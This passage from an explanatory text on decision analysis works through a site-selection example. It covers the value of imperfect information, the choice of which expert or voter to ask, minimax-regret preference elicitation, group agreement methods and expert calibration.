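where both terms use the least favourable probabilities in the set. These can be different probabilities in each term, so the result need not be the ordinary value at any one of them.

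An authority committed to A would regret its choice by 6 points if A's ground is unsound, so its expected regret is 6(1 − p). An authority committed to B would regret its choice by 70 − 61 = 9 points if the ground is sound, so its expected regret is 9p. The authority picks the site with the smaller expected regret, and perfect information about the ground removes that regret. The ordinary value of that information is therefore the smaller of 6(1 − p) and 9p. It rises from zero at p = 0 to 3.6 points at the switching value of 0.4, then falls back to zero at p = 1. The steeper slope is 9, so an error of 0.1 in p changes the value by at most 0.9 points.

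| Reliability of the engineer | Range for p | Ordinary values | Value to the cautious authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 1.8 to 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.35 to 0.79 | 1.26 to 3.6 | 3.15 |

At a reliability of 0.7, the values at the two ends of the range are 3.15 and 1.26. An analyst who checked only these would report a maximum of 3.15 and miss the peak of 3.6 at p = 0.4.

Iskandar proves that the value of perfect information always has this shape. The value is the smallest of several expected regrets, one for each option, and each regret is a straight line in the probabilities. The smallest of several straight lines is concave, so it can bulge upwards between two points but never sag. Its lowest value over a credal set is therefore at a corner and can be found exactly by checking the corners. Its highest value may be anywhere inside the set, usually where two options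 tie, and finding it takes a linear program.

The gap can be large. In the chemotherapy model, Iskandar builds a credal set from 12 defensible combinations of evidence and all their mixtures. The value of perfect information is £329 per patient with the reference combination. The lowest value over the set is £84, at one of the 12. The highest among the 12 is £349, but a mixture of two of them gives £514. If research has to be worth £250 per patient to go ahead, the reference combination supports it while other members of the set do not. (An analyst who regards the 12 as separate scenarios, and sees no sense in mixing them, should stop at £349.)

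With partial information, checking only the corners of the credal set can miss the highest or the lowest value. In Iskandar's example of a signal about one of two unknowns, the value is zero at both ends of the set and 0.36 between them. In other cases the lowest value lies inside the set. A's ground doesn't have this problem because B's and C's average totals do not depend on it, so for the choice of site it behaves like the only unknown.

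### A worst-case value above the whole range

The value under a decision rule can exceed every ordinary value. Suppose there are two states and two options, and nothing is known about which state holds. One option gains 1 in the first state and loses 1 in the second, and the other does the reverse.

If the first state has probability x, the ordinary value of perfect information is 1 − |2x − 1|, which ranges from 0 when the state is certain to 1 when both states are equally likely. Under the worst-case rule, each option guarantees only −1 without information. With perfect information, the decision maker always picks the right option and gets 1, so the information is worth 1 − (−1) = 2.

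The excess arises because the worst-case rule scores each option by its own worst state, and no single probability makes both options bad at once. If the decision maker may toss a coin between the options, the toss guarantees an average of 0 in either state, and the value of information falls to 1, the top of the ordinary range. Iskandar shows that allowing randomised choices always removes the excess. Whether to allow them depends on the decision. A public authority would struggle to defend choosing a building site by lot, and Iskandar excludes randomised choices for medical treatments unless someone could actually carry them out. Allowing them makes no difference for the three sites, because the ground affects only A.

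A cautious decision maker also has to be free to ignore what it learns, so that the value of information under the worst-case rule is never negative. Otherwise, even information that costs nothing can do harm. Iskandar constructs a case in which information has a worst-case value of −½ for someone who has to choose differently after different signals. An authority should therefore not promise in advance to follow a survey whatever else is known.

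All this bears on the dispute between the combination rules over the engineer's and geologist's reports. Learning the state of the ground has much the same value under all four rules:

| Combination rule | Best site by pignistic probability | Value at that probability | Value to the cautious authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dempster | B | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Yager | A | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Averaging | A | 3.5 | 2.3 |
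| PCR5 | A | 3.6 | 3.2 |

The four pignistic probabilities all lie near the switching value, where the rules differ on the site and where information is worth most. An authority that can't decide between the rules can still conclude that finding out about the ground is worth at least 2 points.

### What a point is worth

A value of 2.4 points is hard to compare with anything outside the model. It can meaningfully be divided by the 2.8 points for perfect information, since both are differences between totals, but not by A's 64, since the zero of the scale is arbitrary. Dividing by 2.8 gives a relative value of 86% for the ground and 36% for B's cost. These percentages rank the questions but don't show whether either is worth asking.

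If cost is one of the criteria, the weights convert points of total score into money. *Value of Information in Multi Attribute Decision Making for Autonomy* (Kassoumeh, Pandey and colleagues) defines the value of information as the extra cost that would leave the decision maker as well off with the information as without it. Bhattacharjya and Shachter also convert results to money, because the utilities inside a model have no meaning of their own. With a weight of 0.5 on cost, 2.4 points of total score equal 4.8 points on the cost scale. If each of those cost points represented £200,000, learning about the ground would be worth up to £960,000.

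That price depends heavily on the weights. If the weight on cost falls by 0.05 to 0.45 and the other two rise in proportion, A's average lead over B shrinks to 1.3 points, and learning about the ground is worth 3.44 points. Each point of total score is also equivalent to more cost points than before, so the price rises by almost 60%, to 7.6 cost points or about £1.5 million. An analyst who quotes a price for information should therefore recalculate it across the range of weights that stakeholders would defend.

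The formulas work less well for the weights. Learning that safety deserves a weight of 0.4 changes what a point of V means, whereas learning about the ground does not. The totals before and after a change in weight are in different units, so the difference between them does not measure a gain. It is safer to report which site each weight would favour.

Kassoumeh and colleagues also warn against valuing an expert's knowledge of one criterion as if that criterion were unrelated to the others. They compare two military vehicles on cost, the time to cross terrain and the share of the terrain that is passable. Time and passability are uncertain for one of the vehicles. When time and passability have a correlation of about 0.3, learning both is worth about $175,000, but learning the time alone is worth only about $9,000. This is probably because a longer crossing time then suggests that more of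 the terrain is passable, and the two effects on the vehicle's value nearly cancel.

Where cost is not a criterion, the authority needs another standard. Felli and Hazen leave the result in natural units, such as weeks of life, and ask the decision maker to set the smallest amount that would matter. The Swiss erosion study measures utility by the probability of exposure alone. For the sites, the authority could translate 2.4 points into 8 points of safety (2.4 / 0.3) or 12 points of environment (2.4 / 0.2) and ask its stakeholders what they would give for that. The stakeholders would still have to choose the threshold, but they could picture what they were judging.

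An average gain may also seem a poor guide for a one-time decision. Boncompte Pons and Guerrero Manzano make this point with a classic oil-drilling problem. A company can sell its land for $90,000, or drill at a cost of $100,000 with a one in four chance of a $700,000 profit. Drilling is worth $100,000 on average, and perfect information about the oil is worth $142,500. They argue that no sensible manager would pay more for a survey than for drilling, which would reveal any oil anyway, and they cap the survey's price at $90,000.

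The cap seems wrong for a manager who would otherwise drill, because a survey saves that manager from losing both the drilling cost and the sale if the hole is dry. A manager who pays the full $142,500 for the survey makes $557,500 or loses $52,500. Drilling without a survey makes $700,000 or loses $100,000, with the same probabilities and the same average. A manager who dislikes risk should therefore prefer the survey even at that price. The objection is stronger for a manager who would otherwise sell, since paying for the survey turns a certain $90,000 into a gamble. For the site authority, too, attitude to risk matters more than whether it will ever build again, because learning about the ground gains nothing with probability 0.6 and an average of 6 points with probability 0.4.

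## Choosing which expert to ask, and when to stop

Learning the state of the ground under A is worth 2.4 points to the authority, but only if the source is always right. Experts make mistakes, and they charge a fee whether or not the answer helps. Accounting for these errors and fees can change which expert to ask first.

### What a fallible answer is worth

Suppose the engineer offers to inspect site A and give a plain verdict of "sound" or "unsound". The verdict is right 80% of the time, whichever state the ground is in. The probability of hearing "unsound" is then

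0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44

Of the 0.44 probability of an "unsound" verdict, 0.12 comes from cases where the ground is actually sound, so after that verdict the probability of sound ground is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27. A's average total then falls to 59.1, and the authority gains 1.91 points by switching to B. A verdict of "sound" raises A's average total to 67.9, so the authority still chooses A. Asking the engineer therefore raises the average total of the chosen option by 0.44 × 1.91 = 0.84 points.

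A cost estimator who is always right about B is worth 1.0, so the authority should ask the estimator first, even though the ground is the more valuable fact. If the engineer's accuracy is a, the verdict is worth

2.4a − 5.4(1 − a) = 7.8a − 5.4

The 2.4 (0.4 × 6) is the authority's gain from leaving A when the ground is unsound, and the 5.4 (0.6 × 9) is its loss from leaving A when the ground is sound. Asking the engineer is worth as much as asking the estimator when the engineer's accuracy is 0.82. Below 0.69 the formula is negative, so the authority would do better to ignore the engineer's verdict, and its value is zero.

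Condemning sound ground lowers an engineer's value more here than missing unsound ground at the same rate. An engineer who catches all unsound ground but condemns 20% of sound ground is worth 2.4 − 0.2 × 5.4 = 1.32 points. One who never condemns sound ground but misses 20% of unsound ground is worth 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 points. The authority should therefore ask for both error rates instead of a single accuracy figure.

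### The procedure

1. List the open questions and everyone who could answer each one.
2. Estimate what each answer would be worth, given how often that expert is right.
3. Subtract the fee, in the same units.
4. Ask the question with the highest net value.
5. Update the totals with the answer and recalculate the other values.
6. Repeat until no answer, and no set of answers, is worth its cost.

As before, each point on the cost scale represents £200,000, so a point of total score is worth £400,000. The fees below are invented for the example.

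| Source | Question | Right | Value | Fee | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost estimator | B's cost | always | 1.0 | 0.1 (£40,000) | 0.9 |
| Engineer | A's ground | 80% | 0.84 | 0.3 (£120,000) | 0.54 |
| Drilling firm | A's ground | always | 2.4 | 2.0 (£800,000) | 0.4 |
| Ecologist | C's environment | always | 0 | 0.15 (£60,000) | −0.15 |

The authority asks the estimator. If B's cost is favourable, B totals 66 and overtakes A, which has 64. The engineer's verdict is then worth 1.04 points, more than before, because a verdict of "sound" would raise A to 67.9 and the authority would choose A again. The authority pays for the engineer's visit and then stops, because drilling could still correct a wrong verdict but would be worth at most 1.6 points and costs 2.0.

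If B's cost turns out badly, B drops to 56. Consulting the engineer alone is then worth nothing, because even after a verdict of "unsound" A averages 59.1 and still beats B. Consulting both the engineer and the ecologist is worth 0.2 points, less than their fees, and drilling isn't worth its fee either. The authority stops and builds on A.

Following this plan gains 1.27 points on average after fees. Signing both contracts at the start would gain only 1.12, because the engineer's visit would be wasted half the time. Sometimes an analyst has to fix all the questions in advance, for example when a questionnaire goes out only once. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) treats this as a separate problem from the one in which each question can depend on the answers so far.

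In large projects, the fees may matter less than the delay. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004) point out in *Preference Programming* that, for decisions about where to put a large facility, the cost of eliciting preferences is negligible compared with the cost of the alternatives. But the cost of drilling is not negligible, and neither is a committee's time when it has a hundred options to review.

### Where one question at a time fails

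Step 6 mentions sets of answers because two questions together can be worth a good deal even when no single question is worth anything. Suppose drilling has shown that the ground under A is unsound. A is then worth 55, B averages 61 and C averages 56.

- Asking about B alone is worth 0. If B's cost turns out badly, B falls to 56, which only ties with C.
- Asking about C alone is worth 0. Even at its best, C reaches 60, and B averages 61.
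- Asking about both is worth 1 point. With probability 0.25, B turns out to be 56 and C 60, and switching to C gains 4.

An analyst who evaluates each question on its own would stop here and build on B. The authority should instead ask the estimator, then ask the ecologist only if B's cost turns out to be high. The expected cost of this plan is 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.175 points, for a gain of 1 point.

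Checking every set soon becomes impractical, since ten questions form 1,023 sets. A quick first step is to calculate the value of learning everything that is still unknown. No set of answers can be worth more than that, so if it is below the lowest fee, the authority can stop at once. Otherwise, checking the pairs (45 for ten questions) finds cases like this one, where two answers matter only in combination, but it can miss cases where three do.

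### Choosing questions without probabilities

All these values depend on probabilities, which the authority may not want to supply. Minimax regret needs only the possible totals. The regret of choosing a site is how far its total falls short of the best site's total, once all the facts are in. In the notation of Benabbou, Perny and Viappiani (2017), in *Incremental Elicitation of Choquet Capacities for Multicriteria Choice, Ranking and Sorting Problems*, with Θ for the set of cases that the answers so far allow:

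- Pairwise max regret: PMR(x, y) = the largest value of V(y) − V(x) over Θ
- Max regret: MR(x) = the largest PMR(x, y) over all options y
- Minimax regret: mMR = the smallest MR(x) over all options x

A can total as little as 55 while B totals 66, so the worst regret of choosing A is 11. For B it is 70 − 56 = 14, and for C it is 70 − 52 = 18. The rule picks A, with a minimax regret of 11.

To choose a question, the analyst works out the minimax regret after each possible answer and takes the larger figure.

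| Question | If it turns out well | If it turns out badly | Worst regret left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A's ground | choose A, 0 | choose B, 4 | 4 |
| B's cost | choose B, 4 | choose A, 5 | 5 |
| C's environment | choose A, 11 | choose A, 11 | 11 |

The ground ranks first, as it did when the authority valued perfect answers by their probabilities. But regret does not depend on how likely each case is, so the regret figures of 4 and 5 look almost equal, while the earlier values of 2.4 and 1.0 did not.

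The analyst stops when minimax regret falls to a tolerance chosen beforehand. A tolerance of zero means asking until one option is certainly the best or tied for best. Salo and Hämäläinen call the same quantity the maximum loss of value. They find it appealing because it measures what decision makers risk by stopping now. But they also cite simulations in which rules based on central values, such as the midpoint of each option's range, tended to lose less value on average.

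Looking only one question ahead can fail here too. Once the authority knows that A's ground is unsound, it chooses B, whose worst regret is 4. Learning B's cost or C's environment alone is not sure to reduce that regret, but learning both reduces it to zero.

Minimax regret has no natural way to use the engineer who is right 80% of the time. A verdict that may be wrong rules nothing out, so the worst regret stays at 11. Treating the verdict as certain would lower it to 4, but the guarantee would then be false. For preference questions, *Incremental Elicitation of Rank-Dependent Aggregation Functions based on Bayesian Linear Regression* describes a compromise that keeps a probability distribution over the decision maker's parameters, picks the question that minimises expected regret, and revises the distribution after each answer. A mistaken answer shifts the distribution without permanently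 excluding the true parameters.

### Questions about preferences

Most research on minimax regret concerns questions to decision makers about what they want. Suppose the stakeholders have agreed only that cost matters more than safety, and safety more than environment. A is then the safest choice, with a worst regret of 5, which occurs when cost and safety have weights of ½ each. (Regrets under different weights are in different units, so they are a guide to what to ask and not a price to pay.)

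The current solution strategy is a well-known way to pick the next question. The analyst asks the decision maker to compare the recommended option with the rival that causes its worst regret. This works well with a thousand options, but with three sites it amounts to asking the stakeholders whether they prefer A or B, which is the decision they hired the analyst to help them make.

Benabbou and colleagues use imaginary options instead. *Would you prefer a site that scores 100 on safety and 0 on everything else, or one that scores 37.5 on all three criteria?* Under a weighted mean, the first site totals 100 times the weight on safety and the second totals 37.5, so the answer shows whether that weight is above or below 0.375. Either answer cuts the worst regret from 5 to 1.25. No question of this form about the weight on cost or the weight on environment is guaranteed to reduce it.

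The same form of question works for the Choquet integral, which gives a weight to every set of criteria. A site that scores 100 on every criterion in one set and 0 on the rest has a total of 100 times that set's weight, so each answer directly limits that weight. The analyst sets the score of the all-round site so that the worst regret is the same whichever answer the expert gives. With ten criteria, there are 1,022 sets to ask about, excluding the empty set and the full set. Benabbou and colleagues consider only the sets used to compare the current recommendation with its strongest rival, which number at most 19.

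In tests on simulated decision makers with 10 criteria and 1,000 options, minimax regret fell below 10% of its starting value after about 20 questions, but was still above 70% with random questions. The actual loss from following the recommendation fell below 10% after about eight questions, when minimax regret was still around 30%. An analyst who waits until minimax regret guarantees a loss that small therefore asks many questions that don't improve the choice. The restricted questions also save computing time. At the start of a problem this size, calculating minimax regret took 0.014 seconds, compared with 276 seconds for the current solution strategy with a standard solver.

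Ranking all the options takes more questions than finding the best one. Benabbou and colleagues build the ranking by finding the best option, removing it and repeating the search on the rest, reusing the answers already collected. With five criteria and 1,000 options, completing the ranking took at most about twice as many further questions as finding the best option. Raising the tolerance from 5% to 15% of the initial regret halved the number of questions. However, the simulated decision makers never contradicted themselves, and real people may find it hard to imagine a site with the best possible score on safety and the worst possible score on every other criterion.

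In *Minimax Regret Approaches for Preference Elicitation with Rank-Dependent Aggregators*, Benabbou, Gonzales and colleagues apply minimax regret to the ordered weighted average (OWA) and its weighted versions. Under plain OWA, a site with one score of 100 and the rest 0 totals 100 times the weight on the best score, so comparing it with an all-round site again limits one parameter. *RIGA* uses the same stopping rule for any operator that is linear in its parameters, including the weighted sum, OWA and the Choquet integral.

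### Choosing which voter to ask

When a group decides by vote, the analyst has to choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. *Preference elicitation and robust winner determination for single- and multi-winner social choice* (Lu and Boutilier, 2020) studies this mainly for the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. The method takes the option with the smallest worst-case regret and that option's strongest rival, then selects the voter whose answer could most reduce the rival's possible advantage. If a voter's order for those two is unknown, the question is which of them the voter prefers.

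They compared this with asking at random and with a "volumetric" strategy of asking whatever will reveal the most new preferences. The two data sets are 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and 3,662 complete ballots for 12 candidates in the Dublin North constituency at the 2002 Irish election.

| Comparisons per voter to find the certain winner | Sushi | Dublin North |
| --- | --- | --- |
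| Regret-based | 11.8 | 18.6 |
| Volumetric | 20.6 | 31.8 |
| Random | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| Finding every voter's full ranking | 25 | 33 |

The volumetric strategy did no better than chance. Its questions yielded the most information on average, but much of that information had no bearing on the winner. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020) similarly found that, in simulated robot tasks, questions chosen by regret led to a good solution faster than questions chosen to reduce uncertainty about the weights. Accepting a small risk reduces the number of questions even further. In the Dublin data, the regret-based method reduced regret to 18% of its starting value after 5.8 comparisons per voter, whereas the other two methods needed 24 or more.

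Voters have to wait between questions, because each question depends on what all the other voters have said so far. A committee in one room can work like this, but for experts in different cities it may be better to send questions in batches and accept that a few will be unnecessary.

Benabbou, Di Sabatino Di Diodoro and colleagues (2016), in *Incremental Preference Elicitation in Multi-Attribute Domains for Choice and Ranking*, extend the approach to voters who each weigh several criteria. A voter's answer about one pair of options then narrows the range of weights that voter could hold, which may settle other pairs without further questions. They also repeat Lu and Boutilier's earlier warning that the option with the smallest worst-case regret may be one that could not win under any complete set of votes. That option is a safe compromise while information is missing, but it should not be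 presented as the likely winner.

Other kinds of structure also reduce the number of questions needed. *Multiwinner Voting with Interval Preferences under Incomplete Information* (2025) assumes that the candidates lie along a line and that each voter approves of the candidates in one unbroken stretch of it. An analyst can then find the stretch by repeated halving, and the expected number of questions per voter grows logarithmically rather than linearly with the number of candidates.

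### Question sequences for a sorting model

An authority might want to sort sites into acceptable and unacceptable ones instead of choosing the best. In the model that *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* examines, a site is acceptable if it meets the standard on a sufficient set of criteria. The analyst has to find out which sets are sufficient, with questions such as *Would you accept a site that meets the standards for cost and safety but fails on environment?*

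One answer can settle whether several sets of criteria are enough. If cost and safety are enough together, so is any larger set that contains them, and if they aren't, neither is enough alone. Questions about middle-sized sets are therefore the most efficient, because either answer also settles other sets. The dissertation's most promising algorithm uses such questions. It isn't optimal, but it can use what the decision maker has already said about the importance of the criteria.

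The best order of questions depends on whether the analyst wants to minimize the maximum number of questions or the average. Georges Hansel's method minimizes the maximum, which is 6 questions for three criteria and 462 for ten. Minimizing the average required a search through decision trees, which was feasible in the dissertation only for up to four criteria. According to the dissertation, the number and difficulty of the questions are the main obstacle to practical use. A choice among a few real sites needs far fewer questions, because the analyst can stop as soon as those sites are sorted.

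### Pape's value of agreement

Group members often score the options individually and then meet to agree on the scores. Pape (2017), in *Value of Agreement in Decision Analysis*, asks which option they should discuss first to find the winner quickly. The lowest and highest individual scores give each option a range of totals. If one option's whole range lies below another's, the group can drop the lower option without discussing it, a rule called interval dominance.

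The method first predicts the total that the group would agree on for each option, for instance from the median of the individual scores. The highest predicted total serves as a borderline. An option whose range crosses the borderline is still undecided, and two measures determine which of them to discuss:

- The first counts how many options would no longer cross the borderline if the group agreed on the predicted scores for the option under discussion. This can include other options. If everyone thinks option 4 is better than option 2 on some criterion, agreeing on 4's score there also puts a ceiling on 2's.
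- The second breaks ties. It is the distance from the borderline up to the top of the option's range, and the group discusses the option with the largest distance.

Pape illustrates the first measure with four options, two equally weighted criteria and three participants.

| Option | Range of totals | Predicted total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28 to 97 | 66 |
| 2 | 0 to 76 | 23 |
| 3 | 8 to 57 | 45 |
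| 4 | 37 to 74 | 58 |

The ranges for options 1, 2 and 4 cross the borderline of 66. Agreement on option 4 would settle that option and lower the top of option 2's range from 76 to 64, leaving only option 1 undecided. Agreement on option 1 or option 2 would leave two options undecided. The group should therefore start with option 4, even though it has neither the widest range nor the highest predicted total.

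Pape tested the method on 360 simulated cases with eight assessors, five criteria and 25, 50 or 100 options. The scores were uncertain in 240 of the cases and the weights in the other 120. Pape compared the method with two alternatives, one that starts with the option (or criterion) with the widest range and one that uses a random order.

| Reduction in discussions | Against widest range first | Against random order |
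| --- | --- | --- |
| Scores, choosing one option | 50% | 45% |
| Scores, choosing a portfolio within a budget | 41% | 47% |
| Weights, choosing one option | 8% | 19% |
| Weights, choosing a portfolio | 2% | 12% |

For choosing a single winner, the 50% saving cuts the average from nearly five discussions to a little over two. All three methods need few discussions mainly because they drop options that cannot win. The saving is larger for portfolios. With 100 options that offered similar value for money, Pape's method needed between 18 and 32 discussions on average, while the widest-range-first method needed 50 or more.

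Asking about the widest range first did worse than asking in random order when the group was choosing one option. This rule passes over options with narrow ranges near the top of the scale, which are often the likely winners.

With only five criteria, there was little room for Pape's method to reduce the number of discussions about weights. It averaged about 2.0, compared with about 2.2 for widest range first and about 1.7 for the shortest possible sequence. The two methods also tend to choose the same criteria, since a weight with a wide range affects the totals of all the options at once. Pape doubts that the proposed method is of much practical use for weights.

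The method saved many discussions even when it was less able to predict where a group would settle. Compared with random order, it saved 49% of discussions when the simulated groups usually settled near the median, and 41% when they were equally likely to settle anywhere in the range.

Pape also used the method at Ennovators, a company in London that was hiring a pricing analyst. Three panel members scored 40 candidates and chose ten to interview after only an hour's discussion. Several times, one member had noticed something the others had missed, such as a detail in a CV, and the group moved close to that member's extreme score. The median is a poor prediction of the group's final score when one person knows a relevant fact that the others don't. If the engineer sits on a panel that scores site A for safety, the others should expect to move towards the engineer's score.

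### Checking an expert's calibration

All this assumes that the authority knows how accurate its experts are. For yes-or-no verdicts, it can estimate accuracy by counting past successes, but a short record gives an imprecise estimate. An engineer who was right in 16 of 20 past cases has an estimated accuracy of 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.09. If the true accuracy is one standard error lower, the verdict is worth 0.1 points instead of 0.84, and if it is one standard error higher, 1.5 points.

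Experts who estimate quantities, such as B's cost, need a different test. In Roger Cooke's method, the analyst asks them questions whose answers the analyst already knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time. Each expert then gets a calibration score, which is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores.

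TU Delft's *Expert selection*, a page from an online course, works through an example with three experts and five questions. Expert A's ranges miss the true answer on all five questions, which would happen to a well-calibrated expert less than once in 20,000 attempts. Expert B's ranges miss once and expert C's miss twice.

| Expert | Calibration | Information | Weight without A | Weight with A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
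| A | almost 0 | – | – | 0.00007 |
| B | 0.608 | 0.220 | 0.3 | 0.43 |
| C | 0.327 | 0.971 | 0.7 | 0.57 |

C gets the largest weight despite missing twice, because C's ranges are much narrower. With only five questions, a difference of one miss could easily be luck, so the authority should not conclude much from the difference in calibration between B and C.

Removing A changes the relative weights of B and C, even though A had almost no weight, because the information scores measure each range against a background that A's extreme answers had stretched. For a question with a true answer of 47, removing A moves the median from equal weights from 34.3 to 42.5, but the median from performance weights only from 42.8 to 43.3. An analyst who uses equal weights therefore has more reason to check what happens when each expert is left out.

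The same check works on the choice of site. B is best when the engineer's and the geologist's reports are merged by Dempster's rule. It is still best without the engineer's report, but A is best without the geologist's. The case for B therefore depends on the geologist's report, so the authority should examine the geologist's record first.

### A second expert with the same sources

The authority could also hire a second engineer with the same accuracy of 80%. If it doesn't yet know B's cost and the two engineers err independently, their verdicts together are worth 1.32 points. The first is worth 0.84 alone, so the second adds 0.48. All of this added value comes from cases in which the first engineer says "unsound" and the second disagrees, which returns the probability of sound ground to 0.6 and makes A the best option again. After a first verdict of "sound", a second verdict can't change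 the choice, so the authority shouldn't pay for one.

Engineers who read the same soil samples tend to make the same mistakes. If the second engineer repeats the first engineer's verdict half the time and judges independently otherwise, the second verdict adds 0.24 points, and it adds nothing if the second engineer always repeats the first. The first engineer's verdict also adds less if it relies on the notes behind the original report, because the 0.6 already reflects those notes.

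Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler worked out the limit for numerical estimates in 1985. Suppose n experts have errors of the same size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. However many experts the authority hires, this never exceeds 1/ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, two experts are worth 1.33 independent ones, and a hundred are worth slightly less than 2. A second estimator who uses different price data may therefore be a better buy than a more accurate one who uses the same data as the first.

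### How the questioning can go wrong

An expert's answer may fall outside the range the analyst assumed. Suppose the estimator gives B a cost score of 80, when the analyst had allowed only 50 or 70. B then totals 71, more than A can reach even on sound ground, so the engineer's visit planned next cannot change the choice. At Ennovators, the panel agreed on a score outside every member's range when it realised that a candidate would fit in badly. Pape's remedy is to put the dropped options back and restart the elimination, since some may have been dropped because of the old range.

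The corresponding problem with preference questions is that an answer can contradict earlier ones, so that no set of weights fits them all. Salo and Hämäläinen describe two remedies. The analyst can ask people to withdraw or change earlier statements, but this may make the whole analysis look unreliable. Alternatively, the analyst can show people before each question which answers would be consistent. This avoids embarrassment but may discourage them from admitting that an earlier answer was wrong.

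Stopping as soon as a favoured option leads is harder to detect, because every answer may be true. *Manipulative Elicitation* (2017) defines a similar attack on elections, in which someone collects only the part of the voters' real preferences that makes a chosen candidate win under minimax regret. Suppose an official who wants B hires the estimator and stops if B's cost turns out well. B then wins with probability 0.5. Under the full plan, the authority would go on to ask the engineer, and B would win with probability 0.22. By stopping early, the official skips the question to the engineer, which is worth 1.04 points and would cost 0.3.

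It is safer to write down the stopping rule, with the fees and the tolerance, before the first expert answers. Salo and Hämäläinen give similar advice about decision rules, because group members may otherwise insist on whichever rule supports the option they favour.

Finally, the authority may ask an expert on facts to settle a value judgement. The answer to *Is site A safe enough to build on?* depends on both the probability that the ground is sound and how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the engineer puts the probability at 0.7 and says no, because a careful engineer wants at least 0.9. By the authority's own scores and weights, A is better than B whenever the probability is above 0.4, and at 0.7 it leads by 4.5 points. The authority should ask the engineer only for the probability. If it thinks 0.4 is too low a threshold for safety, its stakeholders should change the weights or set a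 minimum score.
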